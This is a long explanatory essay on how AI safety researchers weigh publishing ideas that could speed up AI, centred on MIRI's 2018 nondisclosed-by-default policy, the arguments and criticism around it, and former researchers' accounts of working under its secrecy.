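# How AI safety researchers decide whether to share ideas that could speed up AI

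## Why a safety researcher might keep an idea private

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of their work is alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. They study the same systems as people who are trying to make AI more powerful, and use much the same tools, so they sometimes find ways to make it more powerful too. They disagree about whether to tell anyone about these ideas.

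Suppose a researcher is studying how a language model learns to keep track of who is speaking in a conversation. She watches the relevant parts of the network form during training and sees that one group of them does nothing for the first third of the run. If developers left that group out until the model needed it, training might cost a tenth less. She has tried this on one small model and doesn't know whether it would work on large ones. She could include the idea in a public post with the rest of her findings, send it privately to a few colleagues she trusts, or say nothing.

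This case is invented and deliberately undramatic. The researcher has a capability idea, which is an idea that would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build if it works. It still counts as one even though she found it while doing safety research and never meant to use it.

A researcher also has options between telling everyone and telling no one. Nonlinear, an organisation that set out to start new projects on long-term risks, listed several in its summary of the writing on dangerous information. She could release only part of the finding, word it so that it is harder to misuse, or hold it back while watching whether others are about to publish the same thing. The summary also gives a reason to favour waiting, which is that she can publish a secret later but cannot take back a post.

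### Information that does harm by spreading

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". People in AI safety usually use "infohazard" to mean the information itself rather than the risk. Both meanings are broad, since plenty of useful knowledge could help somebody do harm, and calling a finding an infohazard does not settle whether to publish it.

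Bostrom divided these hazards by what gets passed on, and three of his types fit the researcher's case. Her code and exact settings would be a data hazard. A sentence saying that the group is unnecessary early in training would be an idea hazard, because a competent engineer could work out the rest (Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb). If the trick is already in an obscure paper, a popular post calling it promising would be an attention hazard, because it would point people to public information that few had a reason to look at.

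Drawing attention to AI can speed it up indirectly, and people often confuse this risk with the risk of sharing capability ideas. A news story that a chatbot has passed a law exam gives an engineer nothing to build with, but it may bring investors, recruits and rival governments into the field. The two risks call for different remedies. A researcher can leave a technical detail out of a post, but if the worry is that people will notice AI at all, most warnings about its dangers raise the same worry. The two risks sometimes overlap. Bostrom observed that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it, and a demonstration of a new AI ability can do this even when it contains no instructions.

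Another problem with the term "infohazard" is that it sounds like information that hurts whoever hears it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained about this in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. He wanted to keep the word for things a person would rather not be told, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that society would much prefer nobody knew, even if it doesn't harm the person who knows it. One example is a recipe for making nuclear weapons cheaply from household materials, which the average person could know without harm and might even profit from. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a later forum post, uses the same definition and gives AI capability insights as the main example. Many people still use "infohazard"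 for both kinds of information.

The researcher is in an awkward position because sharing her idea might get her a paper, a reputation or a job, while any harm would fall on everyone.

### Why safety work turns up capability ideas

Understanding a thing usually makes it easier to improve. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) gave this as the main reason to worry about interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. They compared it with biology, where a better understanding of the body led to better medicine. One researcher they consulted added that developers had found current network designs mostly by "not-very-educated guesswork", which suggests that the designs could be improved a good deal once someone knows what the parts do.

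Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most advances in AI up to 2023 had come from broad insights plus trial and error, and that very few had come from interpretability. They did not find this very reassuring, because a tool that gives real insight into a network should help with both safety and performance. Earlier tools may have done little to speed up AI only because they were still weak. However, Stephen Casper, another researcher they asked, pointed out that many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task. If this is generally true, much interpretability research gives developers little they would want to copy.

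Theoretical work raises the same problem over a longer period. MIRI's *2018 Update* illustrated this with two examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user always knows how large the error could be. It makes no calculation faster, and whoever discovers it can safely share it. Probability theory doesn't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI hoped for a theory of how to build AI that people can aim at a chosen goal, but could not say in advance whether that theory would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and it might take years to find out where an insight led.

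### The argument from time

The basic argument for keeping an idea private is that safety research needs time. If nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, an idea that speeds up AI progress leaves less time to find out. Researchers describe this as shortening "timelines", their term for estimates of how long it will take to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most work.

Most people who accept this still want some technical progress, and they usually call the kind they want differential technological development. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term for a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop a feasible and profitable technology, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies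 arrive. For instance, vaccines should come before biological weapons.

It is hard to tell which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. The same 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early, because it might help against hazards such as self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspected that few people would now class it that way. He also gave examples of technologies that well-informed people classify in opposite ways. A missile shield protects a country but also gives it less to fear from striking first. A method for seeing inside neural networks can likewise both reduce danger and add to it.

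Some researchers argue that their work speeds up AI a little but advances alignment more, so it is beneficial overall. Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this reasoning in most cases and uses a toy model to explain why.

In the model, making an AI system safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. Soares calls the scarce resource serial time, meaning calendar years rather than years of labour. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long pieces. If someone's work brings that date forward by two years, there is no longer enough time, even if the same work also completes the other 900 person-years.

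Sharing an idea can do more harm than good even when its ratio of safety progress to capability progress is favourable, if more people could have made the same safety progress later. Soares thinks much of the observation of present-day models is like this, whereas finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is slow and has to be done in sequence.

He makes clear that the numbers are made up, and the model is more clear-cut than any real situation. If *T* is the number of years remaining, losing two years changes the outcome only if *T* is at least 25 and less than 27. With 40 years left, the project would still have enough time, and with 15 it would have failed anyway. Since nobody knows *T*, it makes sense to read the model in terms of probability. Someone who gives a 2 per cent chance to each year near the threshold would estimate that losing two years lowers the project's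 chance of success by about four percentage points. If the invented researcher's training trick brings the date forward by a week, the same calculation gives a reduction of roughly 0.04 of a point. That is tiny, but many people in this debate believe that human survival is at stake, and there are many researchers with many small tricks.

This argument depends on whether there is safety research that must be done in sequence over many years. If safety turns out to be mostly engineering, or if early AI systems can do much of the thinking themselves, lost calendar years matter less than Soares supposes. Delay also isn't always beneficial. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes the one-time risk of taking a step, such as building superintelligence, from the risk that accumulates each year the world stays as it is. It argues that an extra year before building superintelligence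 would probably help, because AI is probably the most dangerous step. Centuries of delay would not, because each further year of alignment research would achieve less while the risk of some other catastrophic technology kept accumulating.

### The argument for sharing

Safety research also advances when people share it. If the researcher says nothing about her idle components, she also withholds the safety finding, because it is the same observation that could speed up AI. Someone trying to detect when a model learns to deceive might have needed to know how and when such components switch on. Nobody else can check her result either, and she may be wrong.

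Nonlinear's summary lists the problems that build up when a whole field keeps its ideas private: progress slows, people lose track of their colleagues' work, and talented newcomers and funders stay away because the subject looks empty. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who gave his opinion to Hobbhahn and Chan, was largely against secrecy because he thought getting good at interpretability was crucial to alignment. He wanted a large field that included academics and people with no particular interest in safety, and he accepted that some of its published work would help build stronger AI.

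Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because they suggest that the idea is valuable. He also thought that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry might itself be an information hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions could erode fragile habits of truthful reporting.

Keeping an idea private can also use up the serial time that Soares wants to protect, because a theorist cannot build on a colleague's insight until she hears of it. If the insight stays private for three years, the sequence of work that depends on it takes three years longer, unless the people who need it have been told. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who those people are and whether anyone can identify them beforehand.

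### Who has to decide

MIRI is the nonprofit behind much of the early thinking on this question. The *2018 AI safety literature review and charity comparison* described it as the largest group working only on existential risk from AI, with a focus on mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. Its work has since changed a great deal. A copy of its research page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gives its aim as halting the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers.

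Other safety groups have had to decide for themselves whether to share such ideas. Conjecture is a London company founded in 2022 to work on alignment. ARC Evals, now the independent organisation METR, tests what AI models can do without human help, so it regularly learns things about their abilities that the public does not know. Independent researchers often have no employer to consult and no private group to share a draft with, and a public post may be their best chance of a grant or a job. Large AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ many safety researchers, and are also best placed to use a capability idea.

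Much of the argument has taken place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on clear reasoning, and AI has become one of its main subjects. The Alignment Forum is for alignment research. Only approved members can post there directly, but anyone can read it, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Hobbhahn and Chan judged that a typical post on either site reaches few readers, most of them concerned with alignment. But some posts spread much further, so a researcher cannot count on the audience staying small. Nanda's work on "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its examples suddenly learns the general rule, spread among academic researchers after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

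The participants have taken four broad positions:

- Secrecy by default: an organisation keeps its results internal unless it has a specific reason to release them, which has been MIRI's rule since 2018.
- Restraint by the whole community: safety researchers everywhere avoid giving capability ideas to the wider world, and share them, if at all, among people who have promised not to use them to build stronger AI.
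- Decisions idea by idea: researchers weigh what each result offers to safety against what it offers to developers, publish the low-risk work widely and show the rest to a few trusted people first.
- Openness by default: researchers publish unless a result is plainly dangerous, because most ideas speed up AI very little and secrecy does more damage to safety research than to anyone else's.

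## The case for secrecy by default: MIRI's 2018 policy

MIRI's researchers withheld some of their work for years before they had a formal rule about it, and at first danger was not the main reason. A defender of the practice explained on LessWrong that projects trying to build safe AI needed a long-term lead over projects that only wanted powerful AI, and could never build one if they shared every line of research until it became an immediate danger. The defender knew of no existing knowledge that was imminently dangerous. A sceptical reader doubted the plan could work, because a group can hide a small trade secret but not a large body of knowledge that people have to keep developing.

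Some work also stayed private because nobody had written it up. In an earlier appeal to donors, *MIRI update and fundraising case*, MIRI said that technical writing was one of its main bottlenecks and that its public output on one research programme lagged behind its private work.

Yudkowsky (2022) set out the argument about a lead more fully in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI released in May 2022. He listed what a team would need in order to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) without causing a disaster. One requirement was "research closure", the ability to keep ideas and code inside a trusted part of the organisation by default. At the weakest level he described, staff may withhold a finding, but colleagues tell them that someone else will publish it in six months and suspect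 them of arrogance for thinking otherwise. At the level he considered adequate, everyone on the project agrees with closure, and staff pass information only to colleagues who need it.

Yudkowsky thought secrecy was essential because he expected a dangerous period of at least a year. During that time, the team could destroy the world by removing its system's safeguards and running it at full power, but could not yet use the system safely to stop others from doing the same. A careful team would therefore need a lead of more than a year. He guessed that if its main ideas leaked, a careless rival could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour.

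That argument is about an organisation close to building AGI. In 2018, MIRI was a small group working mostly on theory, and it gave other reasons for its policy.

### The rule and the work it covered

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced the policy on 22 November 2018. Most results found at MIRI would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, usually based on "a specific anticipated safety upside". He called such research "nondisclosed-by-default".

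Under this rule, somebody has to say what good releasing a result would do. A result that looks safe but has no obvious use to others working on alignment would normally stay internal.

The policy accompanied a new research programme in which MIRI's staff were writing software to test their ideas. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for better solutions. Most current AI relies on gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors. Developers can do this without understanding how the finished network works. MIRI wanted a method that people could understand and aim from the start. It wasn't trying to beat gradient descent on speed or cost, but it wanted the new method to be as broadly applicable, so AI developers might well be interested in it.

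Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he was confused about what happens when you add eight to it, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought researchers were still similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI system at a goal.

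In making his case for secrecy, he said he was trying to convey what he believed, not to offer an argument that would make any rational person in his position choose the same policy.

### Haste and half-formed ideas

Soares's first reason for the policy was that MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining research to outsiders takes time away from doing it. MIRI considered AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. Soares also believed that efforts to persuade people and build up the field already made up a large majority of the research activity prompted by concern about AGI, so he thought MIRI would add more by working directly on the problem. He expected that work to involve steps that had to be done in sequence, so a slow start could delay everything that came later.

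Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little from the policy. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects and recorded them in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's work in three lines of mathematics. Most scientists could safely skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Soares thought logical induction was at the notebook stage. This MIRI method gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for it, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why it did the research.

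This comparison is awkward because Maxwell had Faraday's notes to read. If Faraday had kept them private until they were clear, Maxwell, who eventually made them clear, might never have seen them. Soares did say that MIRI would consider sharing unfinished ideas with an outside project that had good security, a commitment to the common good and a serious interest in the same questions. He also invited individual researchers to get in touch or apply for a job, but these options only help people who already know they should ask.

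Showing outsiders an idea they can't use yet might still be dangerous, because an idea that is useless to an engineer today may lead to something useful after other people have worked on it for ten years.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

This delayed danger is what separates interval arithmetic from probability theory, MIRI's two examples of what its theory might turn out to resemble.

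Suppose a program needs the square root of a number between 4 and 9. Ordinary arithmetic takes one estimate, say 6, and returns about 2.45. Interval arithmetic takes both bounds and returns 2 and 3. The user is guaranteed that the root lies between those two values, but the computer has to do more work.

If MIRI's theory turned out like this, it would make AI safer without giving anyone a new route to AGI. Soares wanted to spread such a theory as widely as possible once it was reasonably easy to explain, so that developers would adopt it.

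Probability theory is a harder case. An early reader would have been right to say that it could not recognise a cat. To predict that it would help people discover machine learning, that reader would have had to foresee a long series of later inventions, most of them by people not yet born. Even now, an engineer can write a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability.

Soares thought it "quite plausible" that the concepts needed for alignment would also improve capabilities. Since nobody could tell beforehand whether they would, he concluded that MIRI should be conservative about releasing information and sometimes delay release for a very long time.

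Soares also said this worry would matter less if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was already close to producing AGI in 2018. The route from probability theory to image recognition was long, and an insight from MIRI wouldn't have time to follow a similar one. MIRI's work might then mainly help people make deep-learning systems safe, and would be unlikely to change how developers built them. Many people at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible, but staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if they were short.

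Shorter timelines therefore strengthen his argument from haste and weaken his argument from probability theory. Having both arguments makes the policy less dependent on any one forecast. But someone who is confident of short timelines is left mostly with the argument from haste, which is a reason not to spend time on papers and a much weaker reason to keep a finished result secret.

### Researchers who censor themselves

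Soares gave another reason, which applies even if none of MIRI's ideas were dangerous. Researchers who expect to publish everything may start avoiding insights they fear could speed up AI. He reported that many people at MIRI, including himself, flinched away from new ideas when they hadn't first thought through what others might do with them. They usually hadn't, because it was a lot of work.

He considered this a serious loss because alignment and capabilities are so close together. Cautious people avoid ideas that are only probably safe, and he thought those ideas might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. MIRI held "closed" retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a long approval process and the active support of all involved. Participants said they thought more freely there and their discussions ranged further.

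The policy was meant to give researchers the same freedom all the time. A researcher no longer had to consider an idea's danger before telling a colleague. She could leave that question until someone proposed releasing the idea. Soares said this helped even when the fears turned out to be silly. MIRI had felt such fears about logical induction, which it anxiously checked for danger before publishing.

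The evidence is what researchers said about their own thinking. Soares gave no numbers, and a retreat differs from a normal working week in other ways too. His account is still believable, partly because people in another field have noticed something similar. In a LessWrong comment, David Manheim said it resonated with him because people in biosecurity also avoid publicly discussing how to prevent the things they fear, in case they give someone ideas. He thought that separating what one thinks from what one discusses had a real downside.

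However, this argument mainly supports private conversation, and an organisation can talk privately and still publish most of its results. Donald Hobson, another commenter, agreed that MIRI shouldn't broadcast its discussions, since someone might come up with a dangerous idea, but he wanted it to post its work online once it understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe. MIRI could reply that the freedom depends on how strong the promise of secrecy is, and that a researcher who knows her notes will probably be public within a year may start flinching again.

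Soares also suggested that secrecy could spare researchers from wondering how their work will look to others, which he thought takes up a surprising amount of attention. He didn't consider this a major benefit, but he noted that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people. Ben Pace, a LessWrong commenter, found this point the most convincing. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone in the 1940s with giving him confidence in his own ability.

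### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs, and he listed five:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
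- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and put a strain on relationships.

He planned to address only one of these drawbacks, the difficulty of recruiting. MIRI was running workshops for computer scientists, a summer programme and internships, where it could get to know people without publishing anything. He wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, since he thought they got little from MIRI's unfinished ideas. He expected MIRI to suffer most of the other drawbacks in full.

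The same drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and no longer considered outreach its particular strength, so it could accept being less visible. Soares expected research to go faster overall, despite these drawbacks.

The first financial figures MIRI published after announcing the policy do not show whether donors minded it. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported income of just over $5.1 million, 12 per cent less than the year before. It had 637 donors, down 16 per cent, and the number of new donors fell by 27 per cent. These falls are hard to attribute to the policy because it was public for only the last few weeks of 2018, and a cryptocurrency boom had brought MIRI unusually large gifts in 2017.

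### Does unpredictability justify silence or only delay?

Soares argued that MIRI should delay sharing its findings. He wrote that they would eventually have to reach the people building AI to be useful, but that MIRI would later be better able to decide what to release and to whom. It might share a result with the public, with other closed research groups, or only with people it trusted to be careful. He also admitted that waiting would leave others less time to build on a result and might lead them to waste effort rediscovering it.

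Whether delay is better than permanent silence depends on how much MIRI would learn by waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insight has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it does one unit of good, and a 10 per cent chance of speeding up AI, in which case it does ten units of harm.

- Publishing at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 1.0, or −0.1. Saying nothing has a value of zero, so silence is slightly better.
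- MIRI could instead wait three years and then publish unless it had discovered a danger. Suppose the delay reduces the good to two thirds of a unit, so that the expected benefit is 0.6. If three years of work would expose eight dangerous insights out of ten, the expected harm falls to 0.2 and the total is 0.4. Delay is clearly the best choice.
- If three years would expose only one dangerous insight in four, the expected harm is 0.75 and the total is −0.15. MIRI would do better never to publish.

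The size of the harm matters just as much. If the harm is five units instead of ten, publishing at once is worth 0.4, while a three-year delay that exposes one danger in four is worth about 0.2.

Probability theory's use in machine learning became clear only after many people had worked on it for a very long time. A small private team can explore only a few of an idea's consequences, so if MIRI studied an idea privately for ten years and found no harmful use for it, that would be weak evidence that the idea was harmless. The more MIRI's insights resemble probability theory, the less MIRI can learn by waiting, and the more likely a delay is to continue. Soares gave no date by which MIRI would look at an old result again.

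If nobody can foresee which capability ideas an insight will lead to, probably nobody can foresee all the safety ideas it will lead to either. Someone who couldn't have predicted that probability theory would lead to image recognition also couldn't have predicted its use in medical trials. Yet MIRI's rule normally requires a specific safety benefit before release, while a vague danger is enough to withhold an idea. The rule will therefore keep back some ideas whose main effect would have been good.

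MIRI can defend this lopsidedness with the point in Nonlinear's summary that only publication is irreversible. That is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is very large. It doesn't establish how long MIRI should wait, and it is less persuasive to people who think one theoretical insight is unlikely to do much harm.

### How people received the policy

When MIRI's Rob Bensinger linked to the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), most of the people who commented on the policy were sympathetic, though several would be disadvantaged by it. Pace, who commented first, thought that being closed by default was a very bad strategy for building a field but made sense for an organisation that wanted only to make research progress. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights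 that MIRI already had, but he understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial. Hobson was worried about newcomers. He argued that someone who might join MIRI in five years was probably already reading its published work and would arrive better prepared if there was more of it. He thought that even rough notes would find dedicated readers.

Another commenter, rk, asked whether it was consistent to be cautious about deep insights into intelligence while openly sharing work on making systems like today's safe. MIRI soon allowed something similar. Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI (2019) listed among its new staff, had already announced that his research would remain public by default. He and MIRI had agreed that his work was a reasonable exception to the policy, though he still intended to review his results for possible harm before publishing them.

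A commenter on Hubinger's announcement read the policy less strictly. If everyone involved in a research programme thinks it should obviously be public, the commenter wrote, then it should be, without a bureaucratic process. On this reading, the policy existed so that researchers who felt uneasy didn't have to decide too early. This standard is easier to meet than the rule Soares had announced, since it requires agreement among the researchers rather than a specific safety benefit. The commenter also warned that because machine learning rewards publishing, many researchers will decide their work is obviously safe without good evidence.

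A critic writing for donors in 2019 made a different complaint, that donors couldn't fund people just because they claimed to be doing good things. An organisation that publishes little might have found nothing worth publishing, or might be enjoying the feeling of having exciting secrets. The critic also thought that hiding the best work made the field look unproductive to people who might otherwise join it. One reader replied that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work closely even when it was open. A researcher funded by MIRI thought it fair to judge an organisation only by its public work, but said this was no reason to rule out every organisation that keeps some work private.

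Axios reported on the policy in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, describing MIRI as the first prominent research organisation in the field to stop openly publishing all its findings. Researchers were already debating how open to be about work that others might misuse, and Axios called MIRI's policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet". OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Jack Clark, its policy director, told Axios that OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on this. He thought MIRI's step was useful, if only because it "generates data for the community about what the consequences are".

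Secrecy limits how much of that data outsiders can see. Before MIRI adopted the policy, Scott Garrabrant, who led its mathematical research on how AI systems reason and make decisions, publicly predicted how much progress that research would make in each of five areas during 2018. MIRI later found that the published results fell short of his predictions in three of them. But it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, so it warned readers not to treat this comparison as a measure of its overall progress. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would disclose.

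## How MIRI's secrecy worked in practice

Outsiders know how MIRI's secrecy worked mainly from its progress reports and from a few people who worked there. Two former researchers, Jessica Taylor and Thomas Kwa, have described it in detail, though Soares has disputed or qualified parts of both accounts. Taylor left in 2017 and Kwa worked there from September 2022 to September 2023, so neither was there from 2018 to 2020, when the formal policy was new and the closed research programme was MIRI's largest project.

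### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI ran secret projects before it announced its policy in 2018. In a 2021 LessWrong post, Taylor wrote that researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force a colleague on a secret project to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

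Soares recalled that researchers themselves had asked for the secrecy. Several wanted to do closed research, he said, and they kept discussing how private it should be. A project's leader could keep its results and direction private. Keeping the list of participants private was harder, because people who openly named their collaborators might expose someone whose project was meant to stay hidden. Soares remembered telling a group of researchers something like "come to me if you're having trouble" so that they would stop debating privacy and get back to work.

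Taylor replied that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from leadership. She had objected to it and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. Soares believed she was reporting her memory honestly but had misunderstood him in several conversations. Both memories could be partly right, since an offer of help from the head of an organisation can sound like an order.

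Some LessWrong readers thought the rule was normal, because people who do classified work for governments often can't tell colleagues what they are doing and sometimes can't admit that a project exists. Taylor answered that MIRI's rule protected very little, since it hid only who was working on a secret project, and a rival could not learn how to build AI from that. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying which one.

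She seems right that the names were of little use to a rival, though a blunt rule is easy to follow. One reader had the impression that many MIRI researchers chose to keep quiet because it was less work than tracking exactly what they could say, but Taylor insisted that the rule was compulsory.

She also wrote that she was discouraged from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that serious discussion of the question might make it arrive sooner. This goes further than the policy Soares later announced, which was about research results. A forecast doesn't help anyone build AI, so the fear must have been that it would draw attention to AI.

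### The closed programme, 2017 to 2020

MIRI hired quickly for its new research. In its December 2019 appeal to donors, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, and had doubled its research team. One recruit was Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer who was trying to make programming languages that were both highly reliable and highly efficient. MIRI felt it was making steady progress on the closed programme, but its concrete results so far had been disappointing.

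A year later, MIRI stopped making the programme its main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the attempt to find a new basis for AI that did not rely on gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that there had been less concrete progress than expected, so MIRI was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches.

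Neither document explains what the researchers tried. The documents give the aim, the verdict and three possible causes, but not enough detail for a reader to avoid the same failure. When an open research programme fails, outsiders can often find out where it went wrong and sometimes fix it. Here only people inside MIRI could do that, and some of them were still trying to rescue the work when others left for different jobs.

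Besides the closed programme, MIRI ran many other lines of research, and most of that work was also nondisclosed by default. The exceptions included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

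Soares did not suggest secrecy as a cause of the failure, and it is hard to say whether it contributed. The 2020 update offers one clue. During the pandemic, many of the researchers lived and worked together in small groups in the countryside. MIRI reported that this shortened their feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the closed programme. If quicker feedback from colleagues helped them see that the work was failing, criticism from outside might have helped them see it earlier. But MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of the approaches that outsiders favoured, so outsiders' objections might not have persuaded them.

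It is even harder to tell whether the secrets were dangerous. MIRI did not find a practical replacement for gradient descent, which makes it less likely that its notes would have sped up AI. They might have anyway, because a company with many more engineers might have used a fragment of the work, and Soares still had some hope for the theory. Any benefit of secrecy is harm that never happened, which nobody can observe directly. If another group independently published one of MIRI's hidden ideas, developers' response would be evidence of how useful it was. MIRI could also let a few outside experts read the abandoned work and judge how useful it would have been.

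The failure is better evidence about the drawbacks of secrecy, although there is still no comparison group, and plenty of open research on hard problems fails too. MIRI put its main effort into this work for about three years, and other researchers got almost nothing from it that they could use.

### A year inside an information bubble

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a much more detailed account of working under MIRI's secrecy. It is a LessWrong dialogue in which two users of the site, Bird Concept and Raemon, question Kwa, and some of his teammates join in later.

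Kwa worked full time at MIRI until March 2023 and quarter time after that. He belonged to a small team around Vivek Hebbar, whose work he admired. Most members had little research experience. Soares mentored the team part time, talking with them for about four hours a day during one week in every six. The team set out to study the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the possibility that an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not. It later turned to more general questions about how an idealised agent would think.

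The team was a single "info bubble". Members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside it, but could share their own as they saw fit. Soares also kept most of his detailed views about how minds work from the team, because he thought they were close to capability insights. As Kwa understood it, Soares accepted that sharing them would have some benefit, but thought that good researchers could manage without them and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk.

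This reasoning can reinforce itself, because a team that knows less is less likely to succeed, which strengthens the case for telling it even less. By the end of the year, Kwa still had not heard some explanations of the sharp left turn, the team's original subject, because of secrecy.

Soares also had reasons besides secrecy for holding back. Peter Barnett, another member, thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. Barnett guessed that Soares wanted to see whether the team could find good directions themselves, or believed that telling people what to do goes badly.

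The rule about whose ideas could leave the bubble was hard to apply. If Soares suggested an unusual way of thinking about goals, and a month later Kwa used it to work out something about how agents plan, the result would be Kwa's, but he might not have found it without Soares. Bird Concept asked how the team dealt with such cases, and Kwa said they had been a real problem. The whole purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so nearly everything the team produced contained some of it. Before sharing an insight, members would have needed a long conversation about which other ideas it touched on and where those had come from. Kwa thought this discouraged them from sharing anything.

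The people behind the rule worried more about spreading a way of thinking than about revealing any particular result. If Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset that helped with both alignment and capabilities, it might spread from MIRI to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI. Kwa came to think that the team had too little evidence for this worry and should have shared more.

In a later comment he put very rough numbers on the risk. He gave a 15 per cent chance that the mindset was useful for building AI. If it was, he thought there was a 15 per cent chance that it would spread even if the team was careful, and 50 per cent if members talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a total risk of about 2 per cent in the first case and 7.5 per cent in the second. Earlier he would have given a 45 per cent chance that the mindset was useful, which would make the totals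 about 7 and 22.5 per cent.

By the later numbers, caution reduces the risk by about five percentage points. Whether that justifies a year of poor feedback depends on how much harm spreading the mindset would do and how much good faster research would have done, and Kwa's estimate doesn't cover either. He explained that the team had worried because an inexperienced group has only a small chance of a big success, but might spread the mindset by talking about its work whether or not it succeeds, so the project could easily do more harm than good.

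Soares corrected this account on two points. He said he might have ideas that could speed up AI if he put his mind to it, but that this was very different from being confident that any of them worked, since most ideas don't. He also said that his agreement about sharing was with Hebbar, and that team members owed their promises of privacy to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgement. Soares had tried to tell the whole team this, perhaps without success. Kwa then edited his comment to say that Soares had demanded silence in only a couple of cases, and that the team had usually preferred to ask him.

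In practice, therefore, the rule seems to have been stricter than the agreement behind it. Junior researchers who are unsure what they may say, and whose mentor worries about leaks, have good reason to say less than he would allow. An organisation that wants to measure the drawbacks of its secrecy has to include what researchers withhold even though they were allowed to share it.

One loss Kwa could name was early criticism of the work. Near the end of the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher then at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to expect easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. Shlegeris could presumably have made this objection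 months before, and this kind of criticism doesn't depend on seeing someone's most sensitive ideas.

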